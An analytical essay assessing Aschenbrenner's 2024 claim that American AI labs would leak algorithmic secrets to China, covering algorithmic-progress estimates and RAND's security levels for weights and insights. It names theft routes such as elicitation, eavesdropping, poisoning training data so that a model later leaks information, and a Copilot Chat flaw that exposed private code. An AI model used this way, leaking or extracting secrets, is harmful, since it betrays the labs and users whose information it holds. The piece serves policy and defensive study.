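# Algorithmic Secrets, AI Lab Security and Chinese Espionage: The 2024 Argument and the Evidence Since

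## The 2024 argument that AI labs were giving their secrets to China

Algorithmic secrets are unpublished techniques that improve an artificial intelligence (AI) model or make it cheaper to train. Many belong to frontier labs (the companies that train the most capable models), such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. People who work on American AI policy disagree about how many of these techniques reach China, by what routes, and how much that matters.

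The best-known version of this argument is Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* (2024), a series of essays published online on 4 June 2024. In the chapter "Lock Down the Labs", he accuses the American labs of handing the key ideas in AI to the Chinese Communist Party (CCP) through carelessness. Aschenbrenner, a German-born researcher in his early twenties, had worked at OpenAI on a team that studied how to control AI systems smarter than people. OpenAI dismissed him in April 2024 over an alleged leak of information. He disputes the allegation and says a major reason for his dismissal was a memo he wrote to the board about weak security; OpenAI says the memo had nothing to do with it. Fortune (2025) gives the length of *Situational Awareness* as 165 pages and reports that he was known only in certain AI circles before its release.

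Aschenbrenner's sources and financial interests both affect how far to trust him. He states at the front of the essay that everything in it comes from public information, his own ideas, general knowledge of the field or "SF-gossip" (San Francisco gossip), so his account of life inside the labs is testimony and hearsay with few documents behind it. He also had a financial stake in his view of AI's future, since he was raising millions of dollars for an investment fund based on it, as Kannegieter (2024) pointed out in *AI Timelines and National Security*. The fund lost most of its value in July 2026 and then came back with a $400 million bet, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Leopold Aschenbrenner's AI fund lost most of its value*, but its performance is not evidence for or against his claims about spying.

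### How a model is made

A language model begins as a huge set of numbers that aren't yet useful. During training, a computer has the model predict each next token, or word fragment, in a text and adjusts the numbers after each batch of predictions to make later ones slightly better. Training requires compute, data and algorithms. Compute is the amount of calculation. In the essay's first chapter, *I. From GPT-4 to AGI*, Aschenbrenner cites estimates that training GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, took between 8 × 10²⁴ and 4 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Data is the text the model learns from, which for Meta's Llama 3 was more than 15 trillion tokens. Algorithms are the methods for connecting the parts of the model, choosing its size for a given amount of data, and improving it further once it can write.

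When training ends, the numbers stop changing. They are the model's weights, and they fit in a file. Anyone who copies the file and has enough chips can run the model without paying for the training or working out the recipe. But the file is of limited help in building the next, better model, and the recipe matters more for that.

A better method gets the same result from less calculation, so researchers express its value as a multiple of compute. A method that is twice as efficient counts as twice the compute. Effective compute is the amount of compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. Aschenbrenner estimated that each was growing roughly threefold a year. He expected the leading models at the end of 2027 to have about 100,000 times the effective compute of GPT-4.

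From that extrapolation, Aschenbrenner concluded that artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defined as a system that could "fully do the work of an AI researcher or engineer", was "strikingly plausible" by 2027. Kannegieter objected that the forecast rested on leaps of faith about reasoning, made-up answers and the supply of data. Later models have made much of Kannegieter's evidence out of date, including GPT-4's failures at multiplying long numbers, but his point about policy does not depend on it. He argued that if AGI were a decade further off, measures such as nationalising the labs or shutting out foreign researchers would be needless and harmful. *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*, a review in The New Atlantis, allowed that Aschenbrenner was quite possibly wrong but suggested that an unlikely but dangerous outcome might still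 demand attention. The date of AGI mainly affects the urgency of the security argument, since a technique that cuts a rival's computing bill by nine-tenths is worth stealing even if AGI is fifteen years away.

### The six premises

Aschenbrenner did not number his claims. Pulled apart, the argument has six of them, and a reader can accept some and reject others.

1. *American labs hold, or soon will hold, algorithmic secrets worth 10 to 100 times more compute.* The size fits his growth rate. At half an order of magnitude a year, a two-year lead in algorithms equals a cluster of chips ten times larger, and a four-year lead equals one a hundred times larger. He expected American labs to be years ahead by default, because nearly all progress now happened inside them and they had stopped publishing it. By comparison, he guessed that American export controls on chips raised Chinese labs' computing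 costs about threefold, which is one year of algorithmic progress. The larger figures are a forecast: he was describing a lead that would build up over "a few years", and for the secrets leaking in June 2024 he used the figure of three.

2. *The secrets are few enough, and known to few enough people, for a lab to guard.* Thousands of people had access to the most important secrets, he wrote, but probably only dozens needed the working details of any one breakthrough. He pointed to quantitative trading firms such as Jane Street, where an hour's conversation could give away a firm's whole edge and where the edge nonetheless survives. The example cuts both ways. In a later chapter, *The Free World Must Prevail*, Aschenbrenner argues that an AI recipe would also fit into a one-hour call, and that Chinese engineers already have the hands-on skill to use it. A secret that short needs only one person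 to give it away. He also concedes that more people have to know the basic idea than the details. If the basic idea is enough for a competent rival, vetting a few dozen people will not keep it in.

3. *Lab security could not stop ordinary industrial espionage, let alone the Chinese state.* Aschenbrenner described labs with next to no background checks or internal barriers, secrets on easily hacked commercial services, and staff who talked shop at parties. One could, he said, simply look through the office windows. Beyond anecdote he had the recent arrest of a Chinese national whom prosecutors accused of taking AI code from Google, and Google DeepMind's own admission that it stood at the bottom of a security scale modelled on one from the research organisation RAND. He also quoted Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist, who went further than he did: "My own assumption is that all such American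 AI labs are fully penetrated", with nightly downloads of their research and code going to China. Andreessen at least called it an assumption. A year later *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) had the labs "almost certainly CCP-penetrated".

4. *Key breakthroughs would leak to China within 12 to 24 months.* The breakthroughs he had in mind were ways past what he called the data wall. Llama 3 had already used 15 trillion tokens, while a large public scrape of the internet came to about 30 trillion once someone removed the duplicates, and showing a model the same text over and over soon stops helping. The labs were therefore looking for ways to let models learn by practice: reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever worked, and synthetic data, which models write themselves. His comparison was AlphaGo, the Go program that first imitated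 expert games and then became superhuman by playing millions against itself. Language models had done the first step. Whoever found their version of the second would, he thought, hold the key to AGI.

5. *Without the leak China would be stuck, so leakage is its likeliest way to stay competitive.* He did not think that hardware would stop China. Huawei's AI chip was only two to three times worse for the money than Nvidia's, by his estimate, and China had in ten years added about as much electricity capacity as the whole United States possessed. That left algorithms, and China's path was to "outbuild the US and steal the algorithms". Here he made a strong claim, that China would stay at the data wall without American ideas, and a weaker one, that leakage was "probably" its best chance. The strong claim requires that Chinese researchers would not find the ideas on their own. His support for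 it was thin: Chinese models were at best level with the second tier of American labs, some borrowed openly from American designs, and Chinese teams seemed to have driven none of the recent breakthroughs. All of that described the past, in a field where the important ideas had until lately been free to read.

6. *Locking down is worth its cost, and in the end needs the government.* Suppose security slows research by a tenth. A single lab that accepts the delay may lose to its competitors, but the country as a whole, Aschenbrenner argued, does better to keep 90 per cent of its speed as a lead than to lose the entire lead to theft. The sum works only if the leak would otherwise be total and the lock-down would actually stop it. He cared about the lead partly for the sake of safety, since a margin of one or two years would leave time to slow down at a dangerous moment and a margin of one or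 two months would not. On government he relied on an unnamed security expert, who judged that even after a private crash programme China could probably still take the weights of an AGI if it made them its first priority. This is a judgement about weights. For algorithmic secrets, and against everyday economic espionage, Aschenbrenner thought that private companies could probably manage. In *IV. The Project* he predicted that some form of government AGI project would exist by 2027 or 2028, and he compared it to the making of the atomic bomb.

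### Why secrets came before weights

People who worried about AI security in 2024 mostly worried about model weights. Aschenbrenner agreed that weights would matter more in the end, but he argued that labs needed AGI-level security for their ideas several years before they needed it for their weights. A thief who took GPT-4's weights would get one model, soon out of date, and would learn little about how to build its successor. The weights that could change the balance of power between countries would be those of an AGI, which nobody had trained yet. But he thought the labs were already developing the ideas for training it that year, and those ideas would stay useful in every later training run.

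He thought work on weight security also had to start at once, because AGI might arrive in three or four years. Protecting model weights from a determined state would require new hardware and a different data centre design, which would take years and several failed attempts to get right.

Aschenbrenner's worst case was that an American lab would train a model able to do the work of its own researchers, and Chinese agents would steal the weights before the lab had got much use out of it. China could then run many copies of the model and set them to AI research. He believed that millions of such automated researchers might fit a decade of algorithmic progress into a year or less, a runaway process that he and others call an intelligence explosion. China's earlier lag would hardly matter, since the copies could work out the techniques it had lacked. Both countries would then be racing through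 the most dangerous stretch of AI development with no time to spare for safety. He thought the most likely weak point might be the clusters that run finished models for customers. These would also hold the weights and would be much larger than the training clusters, and he feared that companies would guard them less.

He asked for security measures in two stages. First, the labs should immediately adopt the habits of secretive trading firms, and vet, separate and closely monitor the few people who know how a breakthrough works. After that, with government help, they should move to data centres that have no connection to outside networks and are guarded like military bases. Researchers would have security clearances and work in rooms built for classified material, and no one could run code alone. The labs' hardware supply chain would be closely checked, and the National Security Agency would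 regularly carry out test attacks.

### The dated prediction

Aschenbrenner worded the forecast in several ways. The least qualified version is that in the next 12 to 24 months "we will leak key AGI breakthroughs to the CCP", a failure he said would soon be irreversible. Elsewhere in the chapter, he says the United States "may well" supply China with these breakthroughs unless security improves over the same period. In a third version, the labs develop the breakthroughs during that period and promptly leak them. Twelve to 24 months after publication is June 2025 to June 2026.

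For the prediction to have come true, an American lab must by then have found a technique that counts as a key step towards AGI. He named candidates, chiefly reinforcement learning, which makes this condition easier to check. The technique must also have passed from the lab to a Chinese company or the Chinese state while it was still secret. And it must have helped the recipient considerably, because he forecast the loss of a national lead, and a few stolen files would not amount to that. His broad definition of a leak included hacking, bribery, loose talk and even a legal $100 million job offer to someone who knew the secrets. It does not include a Chinese lab finding the technique independently, reading about it in a published paper, or learning from an American model's answers to its users, even if the resulting Chinese model is equally good.

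The forecast is hard to score. Successful spies do not appear in court records, so a short list of prosecutions is weak evidence that little leaked. Rapid progress by a Chinese model is also weak evidence of theft, because there are several legitimate ways to catch up. If Andreessen's assumption was correct, the labs had lost their secrets before the forecast window opened. The best evidence would show when an American lab first had a particular technique, when a Chinese lab first used it, and what could have passed between them in the meantime.

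## What an algorithmic secret is and what it is worth

Aschenbrenner's first premise was that American labs hold, or soon will hold, secrets worth as much as having 10 to 100 times more compute. Whether that is plausible depends first on what counts as a secret, and then on how fast methods improve and how long a lab can keep an improvement to itself.

### What the term covers

The fullest definition comes from RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), which draws on a workshop and follow-up talks with 20 experts in AI and security. It defines an "algorithmic insight" as a new technique, method or piece of design know-how that materially improves an AI system, for instance by making it more capable or cheaper to run. An algorithmic secret is an insight that its owner has not published.

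RAND sorts insights by the stage at which a lab uses them. The first stage is pretraining, the long run in which a model learns to predict text. Insights here include the design of the network, the rule for adjusting its weights, ways of cleaning text, and formulas for choosing the size of the model and the amount of data. The second group of insights improves a model that can already write. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), for example, people compare a model's answers, and training then favours the kind they preferred. The last group makes the finished model faster or gets better answers out of it. In speculative decoding, for example, a small model drafts the text and the large one only has to check it. RAND's examples are all public techniques, because nobody can list the ones a lab still keeps secret.

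The definition excludes model weights, raw training data and compute. Compute includes designs for chips and data centres, but secret software for spreading a training run over many chips would count as an algorithmic secret. The definition also excludes public knowledge, unless a lab has built it into something of its own. These distinctions are not always clear, since a method for cleaning text is an insight even though the text it produces is not, and a thief who takes the weights can work out from them part of how the lab made the model.

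It is harder to decide whether skill counts as an algorithmic secret. RAND counts knowledge that exists only in researchers' heads, but lists engineering talent separately, as something a thief must already have. A sensible test is whether one person can explain the knowledge to another. A researcher can explain in a minute which mixture of data worked best, but cannot pass on the feel for when a training run is about to go wrong, although a rival that hires the researcher gets both.

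Like Aschenbrenner, RAND holds that a stolen insight stays useful from one model to the next, citing RLHF as an example. A rival that had learned the method before its inventors published it could have improved every model it trained afterward. But the rival would also have needed its own compute, data and engineers, and a thief without them could at best sell the method to someone who had them.

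The value of an algorithmic secret has little to do with its size. Some training pipelines run to tens of thousands of lines of code, while other insights fit in a few lines of pseudocode that one person can memorise. The RAND researchers saw no strong link between how valuable an insight is and how easy it is to defend. Their example is the attention mechanism at the centre of the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models. Workshop participants thought an idea of that kind could leak through an overheard phone call.

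### Three hard cases

The learning rate sets how much each training step changes a model's weights, and a learning-rate schedule varies that rate during training. Textbooks describe the idea, so it is not a secret. A lab's own settings might still qualify if they keep a very large run from failing. But the definition requires a material improvement, and *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) found negligible differences between the common schedules in tests on small models.

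The news that an approach works contains no technique, so on a strict reading it is not an algorithmic secret. RAND also words its definition more broadly, to include any know-how that could meaningfully speed up a third party. The news qualifies on that reading, because a rival can use it to decide which experiments to run. It is very hard to keep secret, since a lab reveals it by releasing the product. RAND's example of an insight that outsiders can easily notice and copy is the reasoning model, which works through a problem step by step before it answers. Labs do see a disadvantage in revealing even their results. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published figures on how well OpenAI's successive models predict text. Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, acknowledged that the figures give competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand".

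A list of failed experiments doesn't directly improve any system, but it may be worth more than the schedule because a rival who had it could avoid repeating those experiments. The Chinese lab DeepSeek put the computing cost of the final training run for its V3 model at $5.6 million, and noted that this excluded earlier research and trial runs. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues compare that figure with analysts' estimates that the company had spent well over $500 million on hardware. DeepSeek presumably used much of that hardware for other things, but the final run was clearly a small part of the total cost. The less compute a rival had for experiments, the more the list would help.

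### How long it takes to build a tenfold lead

If the compute needed for a fixed result halves every eight months, a lab whose methods are *t* months ahead of its rival's has a compute advantage of 2^(t/8). A one-year lead gives an advantage of 2.8 times, and a two-year lead gives 8 times. An advantage of 10 times requires a lead of about 27 months, and 100 times requires about 53.

The eight-month figure comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, who studied models from 2012 to 2023 in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. Their 90 per cent interval for the halving time runs from about 2 to 22 months. Aschenbrenner's rate of half an order of magnitude a year is close to their central estimate. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, mentions rumours of a much faster rate, with efficiency gains of ten times a year.

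| Assumed pace | Gain after one year | Months to a tenfold lead | Months to a hundredfold lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute halves every 22 months (slow end of the interval) | 1.5 times | 73 | 146 |
| Compute halves every 8 months (central estimate) | 2.8 times | 27 | 53 |
| Half an order of magnitude a year (Aschenbrenner) | 3.2 times | 24 | 48 |
| Ten times a year (rumour) | 10 times | 12 | 24 |
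| Compute halves every 2 months (fast end of the interval) | 64 times | 7 | 13 |

The interval is so wide that a tenfold lead could take anywhere from seven months to six years. Every row also assumes that the rival learns nothing in the meantime. If the rival instead finds a share *s* of the improvements itself, measured on a logarithmic scale, the lead after *t* months is 2^((1 − s)t/8). On that scale, half of an eightfold gain is a 2.8-fold gain. If the rival finds half of the improvements, a tenfold lead takes 53 months and a hundredfold lead takes nearly nine years.

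So at anything close to the central rate, the premise holds only if American labs make several years of progress that nobody else matches or find something that beats the trend, and Aschenbrenner expected both.

### Where past gains came from

The trend is an average over very unlike discoveries, and it matters to a thief which ones did the work.

Ho and Besiroglu's team fitted a formula to more than 200 results on two standard collections of text, meant to separate the effect of better methods from that of larger models and more data. This is hard to do from the historical record because models grew larger and better over the same years. *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Epoch AI's own account of the research, plots 231 such models, and it is unclear how much of their improvement came from scale. The estimated total gain in efficiency is about 22,000-fold. Gundlach and colleagues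 report Whitfill's (2025) argument that the overlap between scale and apparent efficiency may have inflated the estimate roughly tenfold.

To account for the 22,000 figure, Gundlach and colleagues took a small modern model, replaced one component at a time with an older version, and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same accuracy. Most replacements increased the compute needed by less than a factor of two. The separate gains multiplied to 21.7, but the gain measured in combination was 7.9. Someone who steals ten small tricks should therefore expect a smaller total gain than the product of their separate gains.

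The researchers concluded that most of the missing gain came from changes that help more as training runs get larger. They trained Transformers and LSTMs, the design that Transformers replaced, at a range of sizes. The Transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to reach a modest level of accuracy, and 29 times less to reach a stricter one. Extrapolating these curves to the scale of 2023, they could account for a gain of 3,360 times. The Transformer contributed a factor of 352, and the "Chinchilla" rule, which corrected an earlier formula for dividing compute between a bigger model and more data, contributed a factor of 3.7. On a logarithmic scale, these two changes make up 88 per cent of the gain. Everything else in the reconstruction contributes a factor of about 2.6.

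The extrapolation is a long one, since the largest model in these experiments had 29 million weights. If it holds, the result supports Aschenbrenner's fear of a single leak, because one or two compact ideas can be worth more than all the others combined. But it weakens another part of his case. If most progress comes in rare large steps, a lab may go two years without one, and its secrets from those years will be minor. The labs had also published both of the large steps in this case.

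A thief with little compute would also gain less from a stolen method. Davidson illustrates this with invented numbers for mixture of experts, a design that uses only part of the network for each token. The gain is 1.1 times in a small training run and 4 times in one 100,000 times larger, so a university group that stole such a secret would gain almost nothing. A large Chinese company would lose less of the benefit, since it trains at perhaps a third or a tenth of the American scale. In another of Davidson's invented examples, a lab trains a model with new methods and 3 × 10²⁵ operations. Its old methods would have needed 10²⁶ to match that model, a gain of 3.3 times. When the lab runs the new methods on only 10²⁵ operations, the old ones would have needed 2.5 × 10²⁵ to match the result, a gain of 2.5 times. A thief with a third of the lab's compute would therefore get about a quarter less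 from the stolen methods. Davidson was assessing whether AI could speed up its own development on fixed hardware, but the same calculation applies to theft.

Data may matter more than design. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models on combinations of published training recipes and public text collections, using one of each for every year from 2019 to 2025. They scored the models on ten fairly easy tests. At 10¹⁹ operations, better data had cut the compute needed by a factor of 12 and better recipes by a factor of 3.7. The two gains were nearly independent, so multiplying them gives a total reduction of about 44 times in six years. The compute needed therefore halved every 13 months, which is slower than the trend above.

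The useful thing to steal would be the method of choosing text, such as a small model trained to predict which pages will help. Unlike the Transformer, such a method brings gains in small training runs. The gains may even be smaller in large runs. Patel and Han suggest that a small model has little capacity, so developers must choose its text carefully, whereas a very large one can take in nearly everything. They also think their figure understates the value of work on design, whose main contribution was to make enormous training runs possible without breakdowns.

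All of these studies are based on publicly described methods, so they measure how fast the field moved when it shared its results. Estimating the value of what the labs have kept secret since they stopped publishing requires other evidence, most of which comes from the labs themselves.

### Gains since 2024

Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better. OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning model o3 had about the same loss, but GPT-4o scored 127 on an index of general capability and o3 scored 149. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the difference to reinforcement learning. A measure of pretraining efficiency would not have captured that difference.

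The step from GPT-4o to o3 can be roughly converted into an increase in compute. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 tests into a single scale of capability. GPT-4o scores 1.77 on this scale and o3, on its high setting, scores 2.51. The best models of the day had been improving by 0.55 a year, so the gap equals about 16 months of progress from all causes, including hardware. RAND estimates that effective compute from all causes grows more than tenfold a year. At exactly tenfold, 16 months of growth comes to a little over 20 times, which is within Aschenbrenner's range. This figure may be too high, because o3 also used more compute, both in reinforcement learning and in working out each answer. It may also be too low, because the arrival of reasoning models is already included in the yearly trend, which makes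 the gap count as fewer months. Still, the comparison is the best single piece of evidence that a discovery of the kind Aschenbrenner predicted can be worth ten times more compute.

Epoch AI found in *Have AI capabilities accelerated* that progress sped up on three of four measures around the time labs adopted this kind of training. The old trend continued on the fourth, a set of unusual coding tasks that allows only five attempts and no outside tools.

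OpenAI's loss figures support the same conclusion. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observed that loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, and concluded that the company's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely after pretraining. If so, the OpenAI secrets most worth stealing through most of Aschenbrenner's forecast window were methods for improving a finished base model. RAND describes such methods as typically cheap to apply, so they suit a thief with less money. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimates that, among models anyone can download, capability at a fixed base-model loss rises about half as fast as the best models improve overall, with an interval of 35 to 75 per cent. It is unknown whether the closed American models follow the same pattern.

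Progress in pretraining then sped up as well. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), a post for the evaluation organisation METR, fitted a line to OpenAI's loss figures for 13 models, all measured on a sample of the company's own code. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. If better methods caused the change, a leading lab's unpublished knowledge is worth much more now than the old trend implies.

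But loss also falls when a company uses more compute, and the figures do not separate the two effects. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026), a pseudonymous commenter on the forum LessWrong, suggested that OpenAI had failed for two years to scale up its pretraining. When it solved the problem, around March 2026, two years of ordinary research and a backlog of unused compute took effect together. If so, the pace of discovery has not changed. OpenAI would still, at one point, have held two years of accumulated methods, worth 8 to 10 times the compute at the usual rates of progress. But its lead would have been that large only over a rival that had learned nothing in those years.

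The measurement is also open to doubt. Mowshowitz, who thinks the acceleration is real, mentions the philosopher Toby Ord's concern that the shape of the curve is an artefact, and adds that OpenAI admits the test sample was small. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news summary, two broad indices of capability show no such break. On 5 December, METR researchers offered the hypothesis that models differ in how well they use extra output. Anthropic has since released a loss curve too, but Kaplan's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) points out that such curves leave out everything a model gains from reinforcement learning. The new data therefore make it more likely that some secrets are worth a great deal, but they don't show how much any particular secret is worth.

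### How quickly a secret loses its value

An insight can lose its value because something better replaces it or because others find it too. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call the time this takes its shelf life, and they think it ranges from weeks to years. A thief benefits only from the shelf life that remains once the stolen insight is in use. Suppose a technique triples compute efficiency and the rest of the field will find it in a year. If a spy needs three months to get it and the spy's employer needs another three to build it into a training run, the theft gives the employer six months of threefold efficiency it would not otherwise have had.

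The gap between rival labs gives some idea of how long exclusive progress lasts. In the 2025 benchmark study, the ten best models, from companies including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI, were within about 0.2 of each other on the capability scale. At 0.55 a year, that gap is a little over four months of progress. At the eight-month rate, four months of better methods are worth about one and a half times as much compute. The comparison is imperfect, since a lab with worse methods can catch up by spending more on chips, but it gives little support to the idea that one company stays years ahead.

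Training for reasoning may have taken longer to spread. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist observed that OpenAI's rate of improvement roughly doubled in mid-to-late 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and that Anthropic's did the same only in late 2025. Perhaps the same advance reached Anthropic about a year after OpenAI. Others credit Anthropic's acceleration to AI agents that help write its code. If nostalgebraist is right, a strong competitor needed about a year to get the full benefit of an idea whose existence was public, and the unpublished details, or the compute to use them, were valuable for that long. How Chinese labs arrived at reasoning models is a separate question that depends on what they published and when.

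People outside the labs also find algorithmic improvements. In an open contest to train a small language model (124 million weights) as fast as possible, competitors cut the time 31-fold, according to *Evidence on AI R&D progress from NanoGPT*, a summary of a METR note. One early record came from Muon, a new rule for adjusting the weights, which Chinese developers later used to train the much larger Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5. Most tricks from a contest with such a small model may not work on large ones, but Muon did. Any lab that had been keeping a similar rule secret lost its advantage the day Muon was released. Improvements in data may prove just as hard to keep secret. Patel and Han cite the researcher Ryan Greenblatt's remark that automated researchers could find many of them by training on different sets of text and comparing the results.

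Stolen methods also become outdated as the lab they came from improves. If a thief copied everything an American lab knew on a single day and made no discoveries of its own afterwards, then at the eight-month rate the lab would be eight times as efficient as the thief two years later. To keep up by theft, the thief would need a continuing supply of new methods, for example from an employee who keeps passing on what the lab learns.

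## What it takes to protect secrets and model weights

Aschenbrenner's second premise was that a lab can guard its algorithmic secrets because few people need to know them. How hard that would be depends on who wants to steal them. RAND has published two frameworks that match defences to attackers, one for model weights and one for algorithmic insights.

### Five attackers and five levels of defence

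For *Securing AI Model Weights*, RAND (2024) interviewed 32 experts, including frontier lab staff and government security specialists. Aschenbrenner called the report the best public resource on the subject. The researchers first sorted attacks by operational capacity, meaning the people, time and money behind a single operation.

| Class | Typical attacker | People | Time | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
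| OC1 | Amateur hacker | 1, with limited expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 |
| OC2 | Professional hacker looking for easy targets | 1, broadly capable | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 |
| OC3 | Criminal group, industrial spies or an insider | 10 experienced professionals | Several months | Up to $1 million |
| OC4 | Intelligence agency on a standard operation | 100, with varied skills | A year | Up to $10 million |
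| OC5 | Leading state on a top-priority operation | 1,000, years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion |

OC3 includes both criminal syndicates and disgruntled researchers. A researcher has far less money than a syndicate but already has inside access, and RAND grouped the two because defending against either costs about the same. A state can also appear in more than one class. The leading cyber powers can run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, but only a handful at OC5.

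The researchers then listed 38 ways to steal weights, from exploiting out-of-date software to a military takeover, and asked the experts how feasible each was for every class of attacker. Eight were probably out of reach for the first three classes but feasible for states. The researchers used these scores and further consultation to define five security levels, each meant to stop the attacker class of the same number.

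SL1 is ordinary good practice, such as commercial security software and a second login step. At SL2 the lab keeps the weights on servers and never on laptops. SL3 is the first level that deals with insiders. Fewer people have access to the weights, and they use the model through an interface that makes them hard to copy. At SL4 the lab builds the most important protections into hardware instead of relying on software, including a limit on how fast data can leave. At SL5 the lab keeps the weights on a completely isolated network, except for copies that serve users.

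Each level is a judgement about a single operation, but a state can try more than once. If a defence stops 95 per cent of OC4 operations and a lab faces ten independent ones, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 per cent.

In 2024 RAND judged that nobody could yet achieve SL5. RAND's later *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* concluded that engineers could already use proven technology to build a highly isolated facility for running models, with links that carry data in only one direction. But the facility would have limited connectivity and fixed software, and the study recommends it for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. The problem would remain unsolved for a company that serves millions of customers over the internet.

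The experts mostly agreed about SL1 and SL2, but disagreed more at each higher level. Some thought SL3 was enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation.

### Why people matter more when the target is an idea

Weights are comparatively easy to guard because they form a very large file that a lab can keep in a few places. Most staff who use a model never need to read the file. A model's design is much smaller, and RAND noted in 2024 that it could leave "in the mind of an engineer".

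For insights, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues kept the five attacker classes and catalogued 44 methods of attack, 38 from the work on weights and six new ones. Three of the new methods involve watching or listening from outside the building, from inside it, or over someone's shoulder. A hidden microphone could pick up a whole training method, though it is little use for stealing terabytes of weights. Two other new methods rely on people who talk, either former employees or current ones whom a stranger has drawn into conversation. In the sixth, an attacker tampers with training data so that a model later leaks information.

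The experts rated human methods as highly feasible for all five classes of attacker, including the amateur with $1,000. These methods depend more on the defender's mistakes than on the attacker's skill. In elicitation, for example, someone steers a friendly conversation towards the information they want. AI researchers are used to discussing their work, meet competitors at conferences, and may not know which details their employer considers secret. A former employee can pass on a secret without recognising it as one. Some human methods take resources, such as training an agent to become a strong candidate for a job at a lab, but a thief who wants only one idea may not need those methods.

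These ratings are opinions, and only one of the 20 participants was an expert in AI research, while three were experts in human intelligence. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues refer readers to an appendix for the full scores, but the appendix does not include them, so outsiders cannot compare the ratings for, say, elicitation and blackmail.

A lab's own AI tools can also leak secrets. A coding assistant with access to all the company's code may show an engineer code from a project they aren't allowed to see. In 2025 security researchers demonstrated a flaw in GitHub's Copilot Chat, a widely used assistant, that let outsiders extract code from private projects.

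### What each level adds for insights

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues make compartmentalisation the central principle of their five insight security levels (ISLs). A lab cannot lock every idea in one place, so it limits how much any one person, device or building holds. Each ISL includes the protections of the levels below it and those of the same-numbered level for model weights.

They illustrate the levels with an invented researcher, Dr Chen, whose team chooses training data. Another team has a secret recipe that cuts the compute needed for training, and Dr Chen needs to know how the savings depend on the data. At a lab that doesn't compartmentalize information, a colleague pastes the whole recipe into a chat channel that dozens of people can read, and Dr Chen downloads it to her laptop.

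ISL1 adds only a few measures to the protections for weights, mainly private copies of AI tools for internal tests and software that detects intruders. Dr Chen, or anyone who steals one employee's password, can still open the other team's files and read the full recipe.

At ISL2, teams share sensitive research only with colleagues who need it, though this is a custom with little technical enforcement. The lab also encrypts its laptops, trains staff in security and follows a set procedure when people leave. Dr Chen's manager asks the other team for help, and its leader sends a summary.

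ISL3 is meant to stop insiders and organised crime. The custom becomes a formal system in which each compartment has a code name, a list of authorised people and its own confidentiality agreement. The lab screens new staff, monitors accounts for unusual behaviour and bans personal devices from research. It also blocks the view through its windows, a weakness Aschenbrenner had complained about. Someone with access to the recipe prepares a summary for Dr Chen that leaves out the techniques, and the transfer sets off an alert because the two compartments have never exchanged anything.

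At ISL4 every compartment has its own encryption keys, so an intruder who controls all of one team's computers still cannot read another team's files. Systems that handle the most sensitive work are not connected to the internet. The lab bans outside AI coding assistants, restricts foreign travel and requires staff with top access to report relationships that someone could use to pressure them. Two people must approve Dr Chen's request, and her copy of the summary carries a unique mark that would identify her if the copy leaked.

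At ISL5 the two teams work in separate shielded buildings. Nobody works on secrets from home or belongs to more than one of the top compartments. Some staff may have to live on site. Dr Chen does not know who works on the recipe. Her summary arrives on a removable drive, and two people must be present when it does.

The summary in this example still explains how data affects the recipe, and Patel and Han's experiments suggest that choosing data well can be worth more than the recipe itself. Removing the techniques may therefore leave the more valuable part. If the lab withheld the summary too, its data team would make worse decisions. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues acknowledge the general problem that AI researchers often have to combine ideas from several areas, which makes ISL5's rule of one compartment per person especially hard to follow.

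The workshop participants agreed on the need for compartments, the danger from insiders and the basic measures at ISL1 and ISL2. They disagreed about physical measures such as soundproofed or shielded rooms. Some cybersecurity specialists doubted that these were worth the money, while most participants from the intelligence world thought them essential against states. Both sides accepted that the measures most disruptive to research offered real protection but had serious drawbacks. They disagreed about whether a lab's insights were valuable enough to justify those measures, which is a dispute about Aschenbrenner's first premise.

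### Two terabytes and one kilobyte

RAND defined its security levels in words such as "likely". *Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to the scenario *AI 2027*, defines them with probabilities. A lab reaches a given level for weights if it has a 95 per cent chance of preventing the kind of attacker that level is meant to stop from stealing them within two months. For secrets, Dean imagines ranking the past month's information by usefulness and taking the top 10 kilobytes of plain text. The lab reaches the level if it has a 95 per cent chance of losing no more than one of those kilobytes, about 160 words.

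Dean compares stealing that kilobyte with stealing 2 terabytes of weights in a month. To take the weights, the thief would have to send about 6 megabits a second without a break. A home internet connection can carry that much, but the lab would have a month to notice. Dean describes the difference in size as "around a million times", but by the forecast's own figures it is two billion times.

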